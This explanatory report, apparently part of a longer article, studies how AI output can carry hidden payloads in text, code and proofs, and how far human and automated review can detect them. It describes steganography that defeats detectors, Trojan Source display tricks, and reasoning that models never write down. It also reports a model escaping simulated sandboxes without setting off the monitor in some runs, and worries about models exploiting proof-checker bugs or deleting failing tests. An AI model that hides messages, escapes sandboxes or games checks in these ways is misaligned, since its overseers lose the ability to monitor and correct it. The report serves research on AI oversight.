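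The proofs assume that a payload-carrying text will be compared with other output of the same model, not with human writing. Ziegler and colleagues measured how far their texts diverged from the language model's distribution, because nobody knows the true distribution of English. A warden who expected letters from a human prisoner could still object that a letter sounded like a machine, but a reviewer of a chat model's answers can't, because every answer comes from the model.

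The proofs also assume that ordinary answers are random and that the key stays secret. If a company runs its model at a temperature of zero, an answer that departs from the most likely words is suspicious in itself.

These proofs also assume that the sender controls the random draw. In normal use, the model supplies only the probabilities, and the company's software draws the token. Developers who add watermarks control both. A model trying to hide a message on its own would have to shift its probabilities, which the company can record. The proofs show what someone running a model could do, but they don't cover this case.

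### Flaws that give a payload away

A proof applies to an idealised procedure, and actual software can depart from that procedure. Yan and colleagues compare six methods from the provably secure literature and find that two of them do not exactly preserve the model's probabilities at each step.

Tokens are often fragments of words, so the same letters can divide into tokens in more than one way. A model might write "unable" as "un" followed by "able", while the recipient's software reads it as one token and loses its position in the token sequence. Yan and colleagues list six remedies. Three alter the word probabilities, two others don't guarantee that the message arrives intact, and only one avoids both problems.

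Small departures add up over many tokens. Suppose a repair causes a divergence of 0.001 bits per token, far too little for anyone to notice in a sentence. Over a thousand tokens, the divergence is 1 bit. By Cachin's formula, a warden who never accuses an innocent sender must still miss at least half of such answers. If the warden can examine ten answers together, the divergence is 10 bits and the minimum miss rate falls to about one in a thousand. To do that well, the warden would need to know the model's normal probabilities, as the company that runs the model does.

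Watermarks have a related weakness when a developer uses one key for a long time, as is normal. ArcMark leaves the probabilities unchanged only on average over all possible secrets. In the tests, the secret data at each step came from the key and the three preceding tokens. Whenever the same three tokens recur under the same key, so does the secret data, and ArcMark favours the same continuations for a given message. A monitor that pools many answers might notice that the same words follow a common phrase unusually often. This would be a problem for someone who needed to hide that a message existed, but it hardly matters for a watermark, whose existence is public.

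Readers can notice other flaws without statistics. Yan and colleagues list abrupt endings among the open engineering problems, because a text may stop when the message runs out. One of the sample texts in Ziegler and colleagues' paper ends on the words "and he also". Yan and colleagues also mention that the same model can give slightly different results on different computers, which tends to corrupt the hidden message without exposing it.

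Detectors usually fail to find payloads in experiments on these systems. Qi and colleagues generated 1,000 pairs of texts for each of two collections of prompts, with one text in each pair carrying a payload. Three neural-network detectors had error rates between 49.0 and 50.7 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This agrees with the proof but adds only a little to it, because detectors that look at one text at a time may miss a pattern that would show up if many texts were analyzed together. Yan and colleagues list unrealistic security tests as one of the field's unsolved problems, and they found few detectors based on large language models.

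Researchers also check perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. In ArcMark's tests with one model, the average perplexity of marked texts was within about 3 percent of that of unmarked texts. But individual word choices can shift without changing the average, so a payload may still be detectable when the averages match.

### What readers noticed

Ziegler and colleagues ran one of the first reader studies of text that a neural language model generated to carry a hidden payload. They used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to continue news articles. Online workers read the first three sentences of an article and one further sentence, then said yes or no to whether that sentence was likely to come next. The researchers asked them to consider whether it made sense, was factually correct and was grammatical. Eighty sentences came from each of 11 sources: the original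 human-written articles and three hiding methods at various settings. The researchers discarded work from people who failed attention checks or answered too quickly.

At 1 bit per word, the ratings for the two better methods were statistically indistinguishable from those for the human sentences. Workers accepted sentences carrying up to 3 bits per word more than half the time. A 750-word text would carry 750 bits at 1 bit per word and 2,250 bits at 3.

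Eighty sentences per source is a small sample. If each sentence received one judgement, chance alone could move a score near 50 percent by 11 percentage points in either direction, and the gap between two scores by about 15. Sources reported as "indistinguishable" could therefore still differ by an amount that a larger study would have detected.

The workers saw one continuation at a time, as a reviewer would, but their task was less like a reviewer's because nobody asked them to look for a hidden message and the comparison was with human writing instead of ordinary GPT-2 output. A worker had good reason to reject a sentence claiming that a body painter's volunteers were "drugged and disoriented after their arrival", but GPT-2 wrote similar nonsense without a payload. The low scores at high rates therefore probably reflect the model's limits more than the hidden bits.

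The study also found a trade-off between hiding information from human readers and hiding it from statistical tests. The texts that matched GPT-2's own probabilities most closely carried about 4 bits per word, but readers often found them odd. The texts that passed as human used a temperature of 0.4, which moved them away from the model's normal output and made them easier for a program to detect. Current models write fluently without lowering the temperature, so this trade-off should have largely disappeared, and the GPT-2 results are mainly of historical interest.

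If a method keeps every probability unchanged, theory predicts that readers will score 50 percent when they try to tell answers with a payload from the same model's ordinary answers, because no feasible test can separate the two and reading is a feasible test. This applies even to the experienced readers who identified AI-written articles almost without error. Reader studies are more useful for methods that shift word frequencies, as many watermarks do, and for catching mistakes in software that its designers believe keeps the probabilities unchanged.

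### Twenty million Gemini responses

The largest body of evidence from people comes from SynthID-Text, Google's zero-bit watermark for text, which shows only that the text came from the model. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes a live test in Gemini, Google's chat service. Google sent a random share of users' requests to a version of the model that added the watermark, then compared how often people pressed the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Across nearly 20 million responses, thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01 percent and thumbs-down rates by 0.02 percent, and neither difference was statistically significant.

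This is good evidence that the watermark does not make answers worse in ordinary use, because the requests were real, the assignment was random and the sample was very large. It is much weaker evidence that people cannot perceive the watermark. People press thumbs up or thumbs down only when they like or dislike an answer enough, and most press neither. A reader who found the wording slightly unusual but got the right recipe would have no reason to press thumbs down.

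Suppose readers noticed something odd in one marked answer out of a hundred, and one in a hundred of those readers pressed thumbs-down because of it. The thumbs-down rate would rise by 0.01 percentage points, even though readers had noticed the mark a hundred times as often. If some readers liked the unusual wording and pressed thumbs-up, their ratings would not show that they had noticed it either.

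In a detection task, readers would see marked and unmarked answers from the same model and say which were marked. About 9,600 judgements would give a precise average, as in the listening tests, whereas the live test collected 20 million responses. If each reader judged many answers and got feedback after each one, the task would also show whether anybody could learn to recognise the mark, which casual users' ratings cannot show.

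## Code: a change submitted for review

Programmers usually submit code as a change, a set of added and deleted lines that a colleague reads before it becomes part of the project. A change of 400 lines takes about an hour to review carefully. At 35 characters per line, it is 112,000 bits of plain text, less than a tenth of the raw size of the 256 by 256 picture.

A reviewer can miss something in those lines in three ways. Many choices, such as variable names, don't affect what the program does, so they could carry a payload. Some characters appear on screen differently from how the computer reads them. The reviewer can also read the logic without foreseeing its consequences. Capacity in bits matters mainly for variable names and similar free choices, because a single disguised character or wrong condition can open a security hole.

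### Why code leaves less room than prose

*Entropy* per token is lower in code than in prose because programming languages have strict rules and programmers reuse the same patterns. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a one-line loop that adds up a list of numbers. After the first few tokens, people and models complete it in much the same way, so the rest of the line can carry almost no payload.

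Early measurements used simple models that predict each token from the few before it. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) reports that Java is 3 to 4 bits per token below English, or 8 to 16 times as predictable. The gap must be smaller for current chat models, since some have little more than 1 bit per token even when writing stories.

Grammar only partly explains why code is more repetitive than English. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) found that Java remained more repetitive even after accounting for syntax in several ways. Legal English, technical English and English by second-language writers showed similar repetitiveness. People seem to choose familiar wording when a text is hard to write or has to be exact.

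The entropy in code is often in tokens that are hard to use for a payload. *EARL* (2025) measured a model's entropy across more than 210,000 tokens of hardware code, which describes the circuits of a chip. Entropy was near zero for syntax and highest for tokens that govern control and timing, such as the condition that triggers an action. Unlike swapping "mild" for "fine" in a weather forecast, swapping one condition for another can change what the chip does, so a sender who has to keep the behaviour the same can use only part of the entropy.

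According to *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023), an existing text watermark could break a program by inserting unlikely tokens where the code allows few choices, so the paper's method marks only tokens with high enough entropy. *CodeIP* (2024) embeds short messages, such as the name "GPT", and uses the programming language's grammar to keep the marked code valid. Comments are less constrained because they are prose, and they can carry about as much hidden information per token as prose elsewhere.

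### Watermarks of 4 to 24 bits

*Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (Choi, Gao and Duan, 2026) describes a watermark added to code after a model has written it. The watermark uses the style of variable names and eight pairs of equivalent expressions. It carries 24 bits, enough to distinguish 16.8 million models or versions. The paper compares it with earlier systems of this kind that carry 4 bits, enough to distinguish 16.

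They tested 1,750 Python files, and counted how many bits these choices could hold in each:

| Files | Average length | Room in these choices | Bits per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, shortest group | 42 lines | 35 bits | 0.83 |
| Human-written, middle group | 94 lines | 66 bits | 0.70 |
| Human-written, longest group | 463 lines | 202 bits | 0.44 |
| Written by GPT-4.1 | 109 lines | 92 bits | 0.85 |
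| Written by Llama 4 | 59 lines | 52 bits | 0.88 |

At these rates, a 400-line change can carry about 170 to 350 bits. The capacity could be higher, because this count leaves out comments, function order and the wording of names.

The payload is only 24 bits because the system uses the rest of the available space for repetition and error correction. Choi and colleagues recovered the payload from every unedited file and found none in unmarked files. Renaming eight variables left the payload recoverable in 97.6 percent of the 94-line files but only 1.6 percent of the 42-line files, which have less room for repetition.

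The payload is lost if another model rewrites the program from scratch. Choi and colleagues prove that it then has about a one in 16.8 million chance of surviving, which is no better than guessing. The proof assumes that the new text depends only on what the program does. A model asked to tidy up a file sees the old names and may keep many of them, so an ordinary clean-up gives a weaker guarantee.

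Reviewers can see all of these choices. In one example, the watermark turns `num_val <= 1` into `1 >= NumVal`. The two expressions do the same thing, but many Python programmers would find both the backward comparison and the capitalised name odd, and would probably blame careless style. A project that enforces naming rules automatically would reject some of these changes even if no one suspected a payload.

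Other methods add the watermark while the model is writing. In *WaterMod*, Park, Park and colleagues (2025) put 16 bits into answers of at most 600 tokens to 378 short Python problems. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, their detector scored 98.3 at telling marked code from human-written code. A rival system scored 48.4, although both scored about 98 on news articles. These scores measure whether the detector finds the mark, which it can do while misreading some of the 16 bits.

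The payload also seems to have broken some of the programs. Only 26.2 percent of programs carrying 16 bits passed all their tests, compared with 36.8 percent of those carrying the same system's weaker zero-bit mark. The experiment used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger one might have more correct alternatives to choose from.

### Characters that the screen misrepresents

In November 2021, Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge disclosed a weakness they named Trojan Source. Unicode, the standard for encoding text, includes invisible control characters for mixing left-to-right scripts such as English with right-to-left ones such as Arabic. These characters can change the order in which an editor displays text, but a compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the computer, reads the text in the order the file stores it. A reviewer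 could therefore see a harmless comment where the compiler reads working code.

Boucher and Anderson demonstrated the problem in several widely used languages, including C, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. They also warned about letters that look the same but come from different alphabets. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" have different character codes, so two function names can look identical on screen but refer to different functions.

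Careful reading doesn't help when the display is wrong, but a program can search for the characters instantly. The Rust compiler now rejects code that contains the direction controls unless the programmer explicitly allows them. GCC, a widely used compiler for C, has warned about them since version 12. GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, shows a banner above affected files, and the editor VS Code highlights invisible and confusable characters.

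The Rust team also searched every package version in the language's public registry and found the direction controls in five packages, none of them malicious. Lookalike letters are harder to police, because programmers who write in Russian or Greek have good reasons to use them.

Warnings help only people whose tools display them and who heed them. In October 2025, four years after Trojan Source, the company Koi Security reported that people were installing malicious VS Code extensions with part of their code written in characters that the editor displayed as blank space.

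### What reviewers miss in plain sight

Experiments with planted or known flaws give the best evidence of what people overlook in correctly displayed code. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security weaknesses. None of them found all seven, and on average they found two or three. More experienced developers were not reliably better. Developers who reported more real weaknesses also reported more false ones.

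Adding reviewers helps, but a group can still miss weaknesses. If each person had an independent one-in-three chance of finding each of the seven weaknesses, a group of ten would still have about a 12 percent chance of missing at least one. The real chance is probably higher, because some weaknesses are hard for everyone to find.

Reviewers' expectations strongly affect what they notice. In *Less is More* (Braz and colleagues, 2022), 150 people, most with at least three years of professional experience, reviewed a code change online. Those asked to focus on security were about eight times as likely to find the vulnerability. Giving them a security checklist as well brought no significant further gain, even when it was tailored to the vulnerabilities in that change.

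Some flaws remain hard to see even with a warning. In an earlier experiment by Braz and colleagues (2021), 146 developers reviewed code that failed to check its input properly, a common and well-known mistake. Those who missed it got a second chance after a warning that the code contained a vulnerability, but 60 of the 146 (41 percent) still could not find it. An instruction to watch for security problems addresses inattention, but these 60 developers seem to have lacked the knowledge to recognise the flaw.

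In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024), OpenAI had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. Paid human reviewers caught about a quarter of the bugs, and a model that OpenAI had trained to criticise code caught about 85 percent. The comparison favours the model because it had been trained on inserted bugs of the same kind. The model also raised more false alarms than people did, though people working with it raised fewer than the model alone.

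Human reviewers notice problems that automatic tests miss. In a 2026 study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the projects' tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. Their reasons included poor code quality as well as faults in the program's behaviour, so a rejection does not necessarily mean that the reviewer found a dangerous flaw.

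Many teams now give reviewers an AI-written report to start from. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested this with 29 experts and recorded over 50 hours of reviewing. Reviewers who started from an automated review concentrated on the places it pointed to instead of searching elsewhere. They found a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones, and they saved no time.

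Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a way to calculate what a second check is worth. Let b be the chance that the author of a change introduces a flaw, and t the chance that the checker misses it. Both vary with the difficulty of the task. The chance that a flaw gets past both is

P = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t),

where E is the average over all tasks and Cov, the covariance, is positive when the author and the checker tend to fail on the same tasks.

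Suppose a model introduces a flaw in 10 percent of changes and the checker misses 20 percent of flaws on an average task. If their failures were unrelated, 2 percent of changes would contain a flaw that the checker missed. Now suppose that a tenth of the tasks are hard, and that on those the model introduces a flaw in 55 percent of changes and the checker misses 80 percent of flaws. If both averages across all tasks stay the same, the share of changes with a missed flaw rises to 5 percent.

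Two models trained on much the same code are likely to share such blind spots, although Ghanem treats this as a hypothesis for the full chain of writing, defending and testing software. A person can be a more independent check, but loses some of that independence by reading the automated report first, which is consistent with how Tufano and colleagues' experts behaved. Reviewers could guard against this with little effort by recording their own findings before they open the report.

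### Lines per hour

SmartBear, a company that sells code-review software, published the best-known figures on reviewing speed in 2006, from a study at Cisco. The study covered 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code over ten months. When reviewers went faster than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87 percent of cases. SmartBear recommended reviewing fewer than 300 to 500 lines an hour and no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time.

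Kemerer and Paulk (2009) studied programmers reviewing their own work in a training course and found that 200 lines an hour or less was an effective rate. Even at that rate, the reviews caught only a little over half of the defects. A rate of 400 lines an hour, or nine seconds per line, is therefore optimistic for a careful review. Both studies predate AI-written code, but a tidy style that makes code quicker to read does not make its consequences quicker to work out.

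### Seventeen million lines that nobody has to read

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where the zeta function equals zero. The proof is 17 million lines long. Reading it at 400 lines an hour would take 42,500 hours, or almost eleven years for three reviewers who each manage 25 hours of careful checking a week.

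A shorter version of 76,000 lines appeared five days later, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with computer checks. Reading it would take 190 hours, or two and a half weeks for the same three reviewers. These estimates are probably low, because they assume that a line of proof is no harder to follow than a line of ordinary code.

Nobody had to read either version to establish that the hypothesis is true, because the proof is in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. According to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), one independently written checker went through the full proof in under 28 minutes.

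The kernel alone does not settle the matter. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies four separate points:

- The statement in Lean correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed on their own machines.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared them.
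- The proof is valid, according to several checkers written in different programming languages.

Lean also lets an author declare any statement an axiom, a starting point that needs no proof. Someone could "prove" the hypothesis by assuming it, and the kernel would accept every step. Reviewers therefore have Lean list the axioms behind a theorem. Sutherland's list contains only the three standard axioms that ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on.

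A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people found many bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers that year, partly because AI models had become good at finding them. Some worried that a model asked for a proof might exploit such a bug instead of finding a valid proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen a model do this unless someone asked it to.

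Using several checkers reduces the danger, because a false proof would have to get past all of them. Breitner had just written con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. The communities ran con-leche and a similar program on an exported copy of the Riemann proof with all executable code removed, so malicious instructions in the original files could not have influenced the result.

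Proof checkers establish that a proof is valid without explaining why the theorem is true. Mathematicians still have to read some of the proof to learn its new ideas, which is one use for the shorter version.

The checkers also do not detect payloads. A valid proof remains valid whatever its author calls the intermediate steps, so certification does not reduce the room for hidden data. If Lean offered as much room per line as the longest Python files that Choi and colleagues tested, 17 million lines could hold about 7.5 million bits, or more than 900,000 characters, in names and equivalent expressions.

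### The lines that people still have to read

A computer can check that a proof matches a statement, but a person has to judge whether the statement means what mathematicians intend. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the project, shows that two files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 support it.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the statement's twenty-odd lines clause by clause. The Riemann hypothesis takes its wording from Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library, which experts had already examined. Alpöge's release also proves a more general result about related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, and the three statements for those were new. They concern zeros whose real part lies strictly between 0 and 1. Some of these functions have zeros at exactly 0, so writing "0 or more" instead of "more than 0" would have made the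 statement false.

People tend to notice an error of that kind, because nobody can prove a false statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog about Lean, gives another example. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write the theorem in Lean allows a, b and c to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ equals 0³. Lean accepts the two-line statement as well-formed, but no proof of it would compile.

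Errors that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. Suppose an author mixed up two limits and wrote that every zero with a real part above 0.6 and below 0.4 has some property. No number meets both conditions, so the claim is true and trivial to prove. Every checker would accept it, and only a person who read the statement would notice the mistake.

The statement can itself be long if the library lacks the necessary definitions. Xena describes two such cases. In one, the company Axiom has proved in Lean the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. In the other, the code states the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, without proving it.

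| Statement | New lines that define it | Reading time at 400 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation | twenty-odd | about 3 minutes |
| Classification of finite simple groups | about 5,600 | 14 hours |
| Hodge conjecture | over 10,000 | over 25 hours |

Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions behind Axiom's theorem. Xena argues that the successful proof is by far the strongest evidence that the definitions are right, since a wrong one would probably have made the theorem false. This reasoning gives little protection against an error that made the theorem easier to prove.

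Readers can also assume that a checked proof covers more than it does. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of some 290 theorems does not state the paper's main result, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. For one paper about a problem open since 1960, the Lean code proves only a corollary. Someone who saw "checked in Lean" next to the title and did not open the file could wrongly believe that the computer had verified the main result.

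### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Programmers can use the same approach on ordinary software, where the statement describes what a program must or must not do. Anthropic and its partner Theorem report in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. All of them come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source code by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

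Such tests try only some inputs, while the proofs cover every input up to a maximum size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives that size as 64 megabytes, or about 500 million bits. There are roughly 2 to the power 500 million possible inputs, too many to test them all.

At 400 lines an hour, a person would need 450,000 hours to read the 180 million lines of proof. According to OpenNET's report on the project (2026), the proof is about 600,000 lines long for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The report also credits Claude with finding hundreds of bugs during the project that earlier testing had missed, including one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Attempting a proof therefore helps a reviewer even when the original code is faulty.

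The proofs concern compiled code, the instructions that the processor runs, so a misleading display of the source code, as in Trojan Source, cannot affect the properties they cover. Many other AI-written proofs concern a simplified description of a program. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) warn that such a proof covers only the description, which may differ from the real program. Both authors work for a company that sells verification services, but their warning is valid regardless.

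The 239 test programs must exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Several things that a reviewer might care about fall outside that property:

- The proofs assume a particular type of processor, RISC-V, and a simplified model of the Linux operating system. The same library compiled for a laptop with another processor consists of different instructions.
- Functions that the test programs never call remain unproved, as does behaviour on inputs over the size limit.
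- A program can exit normally after it has revealed a password or skipped a permission check.
- Names and comments in the source code could carry a payload, since most of them disappear when the code is compiled.

The proofs also don't show that the results are correct. Proving that requires a precise description of the right answer. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows its published standard. Many programs have no such standard, and Ghanem notes that checking code against a specification cannot reveal errors in the specification itself. People therefore have to read the test programs to find out what the no-crash proofs cover. A typical test for an image library passes a file to the decoder and discards the resulting picture, so the proof would also hold for a decoder that turned every file into a blank image.

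## Chain of thought: reasoning text of thirty thousand words

A person reading at the average speed of 238 words per minute needs about two hours to read 30,000 words of a model's reasoning. When UK AISI tested how well models control what they write while reasoning, some of the reasoning texts were tens of thousands of words long, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

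Thirty thousand words are about 40,000 tokens. The entropy measured for chat models answering questions ranges from 0.36 to 1.12 bits per token. At that rate, the text could hold a payload of roughly 14,000 to 45,000 bits, or 1,800 to 5,600 characters. A model can also get one plain, uncoded sentence past a reviewer who has only 15 minutes.

In 13 minutes, that reviewer can read a tenth of the text. If the pages are chosen at random, any particular sentence has a one-in-ten chance of being read. But if the model mentions a plan in twenty scattered places, the reviewer has an 88 percent chance of reading at least one of them. Spot checks are therefore much more likely to catch a scheme that takes a lot of written planning than a single remark.

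### Why developers read reasoning text

Reasoning text can explain an action that would otherwise be ambiguous. Someone who sees only that a model deleted a test file has to guess why, but the motive is clear if the model had just written that the test would keep failing and should go. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend that developers invest in checking this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warn that the method misses some misbehaviour and may stop working as models change.

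Their argument depends on how current language models compute. Nearly all of them are transformers, which pass numbers up through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen to a little over a hundred. Each layer can use the results of the layers below it, for the current token and for earlier ones. But a result from the top of the stack can return to the bottom only as a written token, which the model reads when it starts on the next one. A calculation with more sequential steps than the stack has layers must therefore pass through the text.

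Each clue in a treasure hunt gives the location of the next. If each layer can follow one clue, a model with 100 layers can follow at most 100 clues without writing anything. To follow 1,000, it has to write down its position at least nine times along the way.

Other long calculations need much less depth. A model can add 1,000 numbers in only ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) contrasts a running count with a shell game, in which the player has to find a ball under one of five cups after a series of moves. A transformer can keep the count without writing it down, so a correct total doesn't show that the model used its text. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a transformer of fixed size can track the ball for only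 a limited number of moves without writing down intermediate steps.

Schulz and colleagues point out that this lets developers draw conclusions from missing reasoning. If a harmful plan would take long reasoning and the text contains no such reasoning, the model probably did not work out the plan. The inference fails if the model can do the necessary reasoning without writing it down, or can disguise it as reasoning about something else.

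Korbak and colleagues also rely on models' habit of writing down steps they could have done silently, which reveals the models' intentions even on easy tasks. This habit offers weaker protection than a limit on what models can compute silently, because further training or a simple instruction can change it.

Tests support reading a model's reasoning while it is available. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitoring the reasoning caught more than monitoring actions alone, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. For human reviewers, a longer text may contain more evidence but takes more hours to read. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which one frontier model checks another's actions and reasoning. Human reviewers can then concentrate on the passages that the monitor flags.

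AISI also tested a monitor that received only the models' actions. AISI asked the models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that restrict what a model can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions.

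### Do people understand what they read?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell how the steps in a reasoning text depend on each other. They first changed the text and measured which earlier steps affected a later one. They then asked participants to identify the step that had affected it.

Participants answered 29 percent of the questions correctly, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. Even on questions where participants largely agreed, the majority vote was right only 42 percent of the time. Identifying one of four equally likely options takes 2 bits. If wrong answers are evenly spread across the other three options, an answer that is right 29 percent of the time provides about 0.006 bits, and one that is right 42 percent of the time provides about 0.1 bits.

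The participants may have understood every sentence, but they could not tell which sentences had influenced the model. If a model writes that a customer might object to a charge and then asks the customer for permission, a reviewer will naturally conclude that the possible objection led to the request, but the model might have asked anyway. This uncertainty matters when a developer reads a log to find out why something went wrong, and much less when the log contains an outright admission.

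The method may partly explain the low scores. If a model states an intermediate result twice, deleting one mention may change nothing, even though a reader could reasonably say the next step uses it. The experiment also tested links between individual steps, and people may be better at judging what a whole text is about.

Some reasoning text is hard to follow even sentence by sentence. Jose (2025) examined 14 reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. All except Claude produced passages that neither people nor AI monitors could understand, then returned to readable prose for the final answer. Legibility was worse on harder questions, where the argument for written reasoning is strongest.

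It is unclear how much the garbled passages contribute to the model's answers. When Jose made a model use only the legible parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53 percent, which suggests that the rest contributed something. But removing text also leaves the model with a disjointed argument unlike anything it would normally write, which could cause some of the drop. Across repeated attempts at the same questions, legibility did not correlate with correct answers. Jose considers several explanations for the garbled text, including hidden messages, side effects of training and leftover words that no longer have a function.

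A garbled passage is at least a visible warning to a reviewer, and a program can find such passages quickly even though it cannot translate them. Levy and colleagues' result is harder to guard against, because fluent text gives a reader no reason to doubt its apparent meaning.

### Steps that the model never writes

In December 2026, UK AISI published measurements of how much models can do without writing out their reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected.

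The researchers gave models maths problems to solve without written working, and rated each problem by how long a student strong at competition maths would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, 凤凰网 reports. The best model tested before it had reached about 6 minutes. Both figures estimate the difficulty of the problems, not how long the model spent on them. They apply only to maths, so they don't show that Astra could silently plan a 40-minute task of another kind.

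*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reaches a similar result on a more varied set of tasks, including puzzles and questions about cause and effect. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Without written reasoning, Astra's time horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, though it could be from 8 minutes to an hour. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, so few were hard enough to show its limit.

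The same team had used data from 2019 to April 2026 to forecast unwritten time horizons. Its median prediction was that they could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and it expected 30 minutes by the end of the decade. If the central estimate for Astra is right, progress is several years ahead of that forecast.

Reading the text more carefully cannot recover these steps. Suppose a model is asked for 17 × 24 and answers "408". It could have added 17 × 20 and 17 × 4, subtracted 17 from 17 × 25, or recalled the answer from its training data. If all three routes lead to the same text with the same probability, the mutual information between the route and the text is zero, so the text gives a reader no evidence of which route the model took.

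Anyone with the key can read an encrypted payload because it is in the text, but no key can recover a reasoning step that left no mark there. Paraphrasing, which might destroy a hidden message, cannot recover the step either. In practice, the route a model took to its answer may make some wordings slightly more likely than others. A reviewer would need many answers and a good idea of the possible routes to infer the route from such a faint trace.

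The steps exist as numbers inside the network while it runs. The company that operates the model can record those numbers, and researchers with access to them can try to work out what they represent. Someone who receives only the text does not have that access.

A reviewer of a 30,000-word text can still expect to find much of the reasoning behind a task that takes days. But if Astra can solve a problem that takes a strong student 40 minutes without writing out its reasoning, the reviewer cannot assume that every important step is in the text.

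### Why more of the reasoning is going unwritten

Better text prediction seems to be one reason models can do more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports this effect in models with lower perplexity, meaning better text prediction, after their initial training. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also finds a strong correlation between perplexity and unwritten reasoning, and urges all the leading companies to publish the relationship for their own models.

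If this pattern holds, reasoning text will become less informative without anyone intending it, because companies lower perplexity to make their models more capable. The OpenAI researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning, although they call their measures imperfect proxies. A model may still write out the solution to a problem it could solve without doing so.

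The Stack, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI as saying that Astra's chains of thought are often shorter and "omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs". Empty or nearly empty ones are also more common than before. OpenAI connects this with Astra's greater ability to complete tasks without writing out its reasoning.

Models are also getting better at leaving things out on request. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its models' control over their reasoning text was too limited to pose a major risk to monitoring. Larger models had more control, but control declined with longer reasoning and with additional training after the initial stage. The November study found that some later training, including reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase control. The effect of later training therefore probably depends on the kind of training.

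AISI's December results are consistent with the later findings. When told to omit specified content from their reasoning, recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. This suggests that a very long text is more likely to reveal the omitted content somewhere, although a human or automated reviewer has to read enough of the text to find it. AISI gives no figures on how often models leave content out in normal use.

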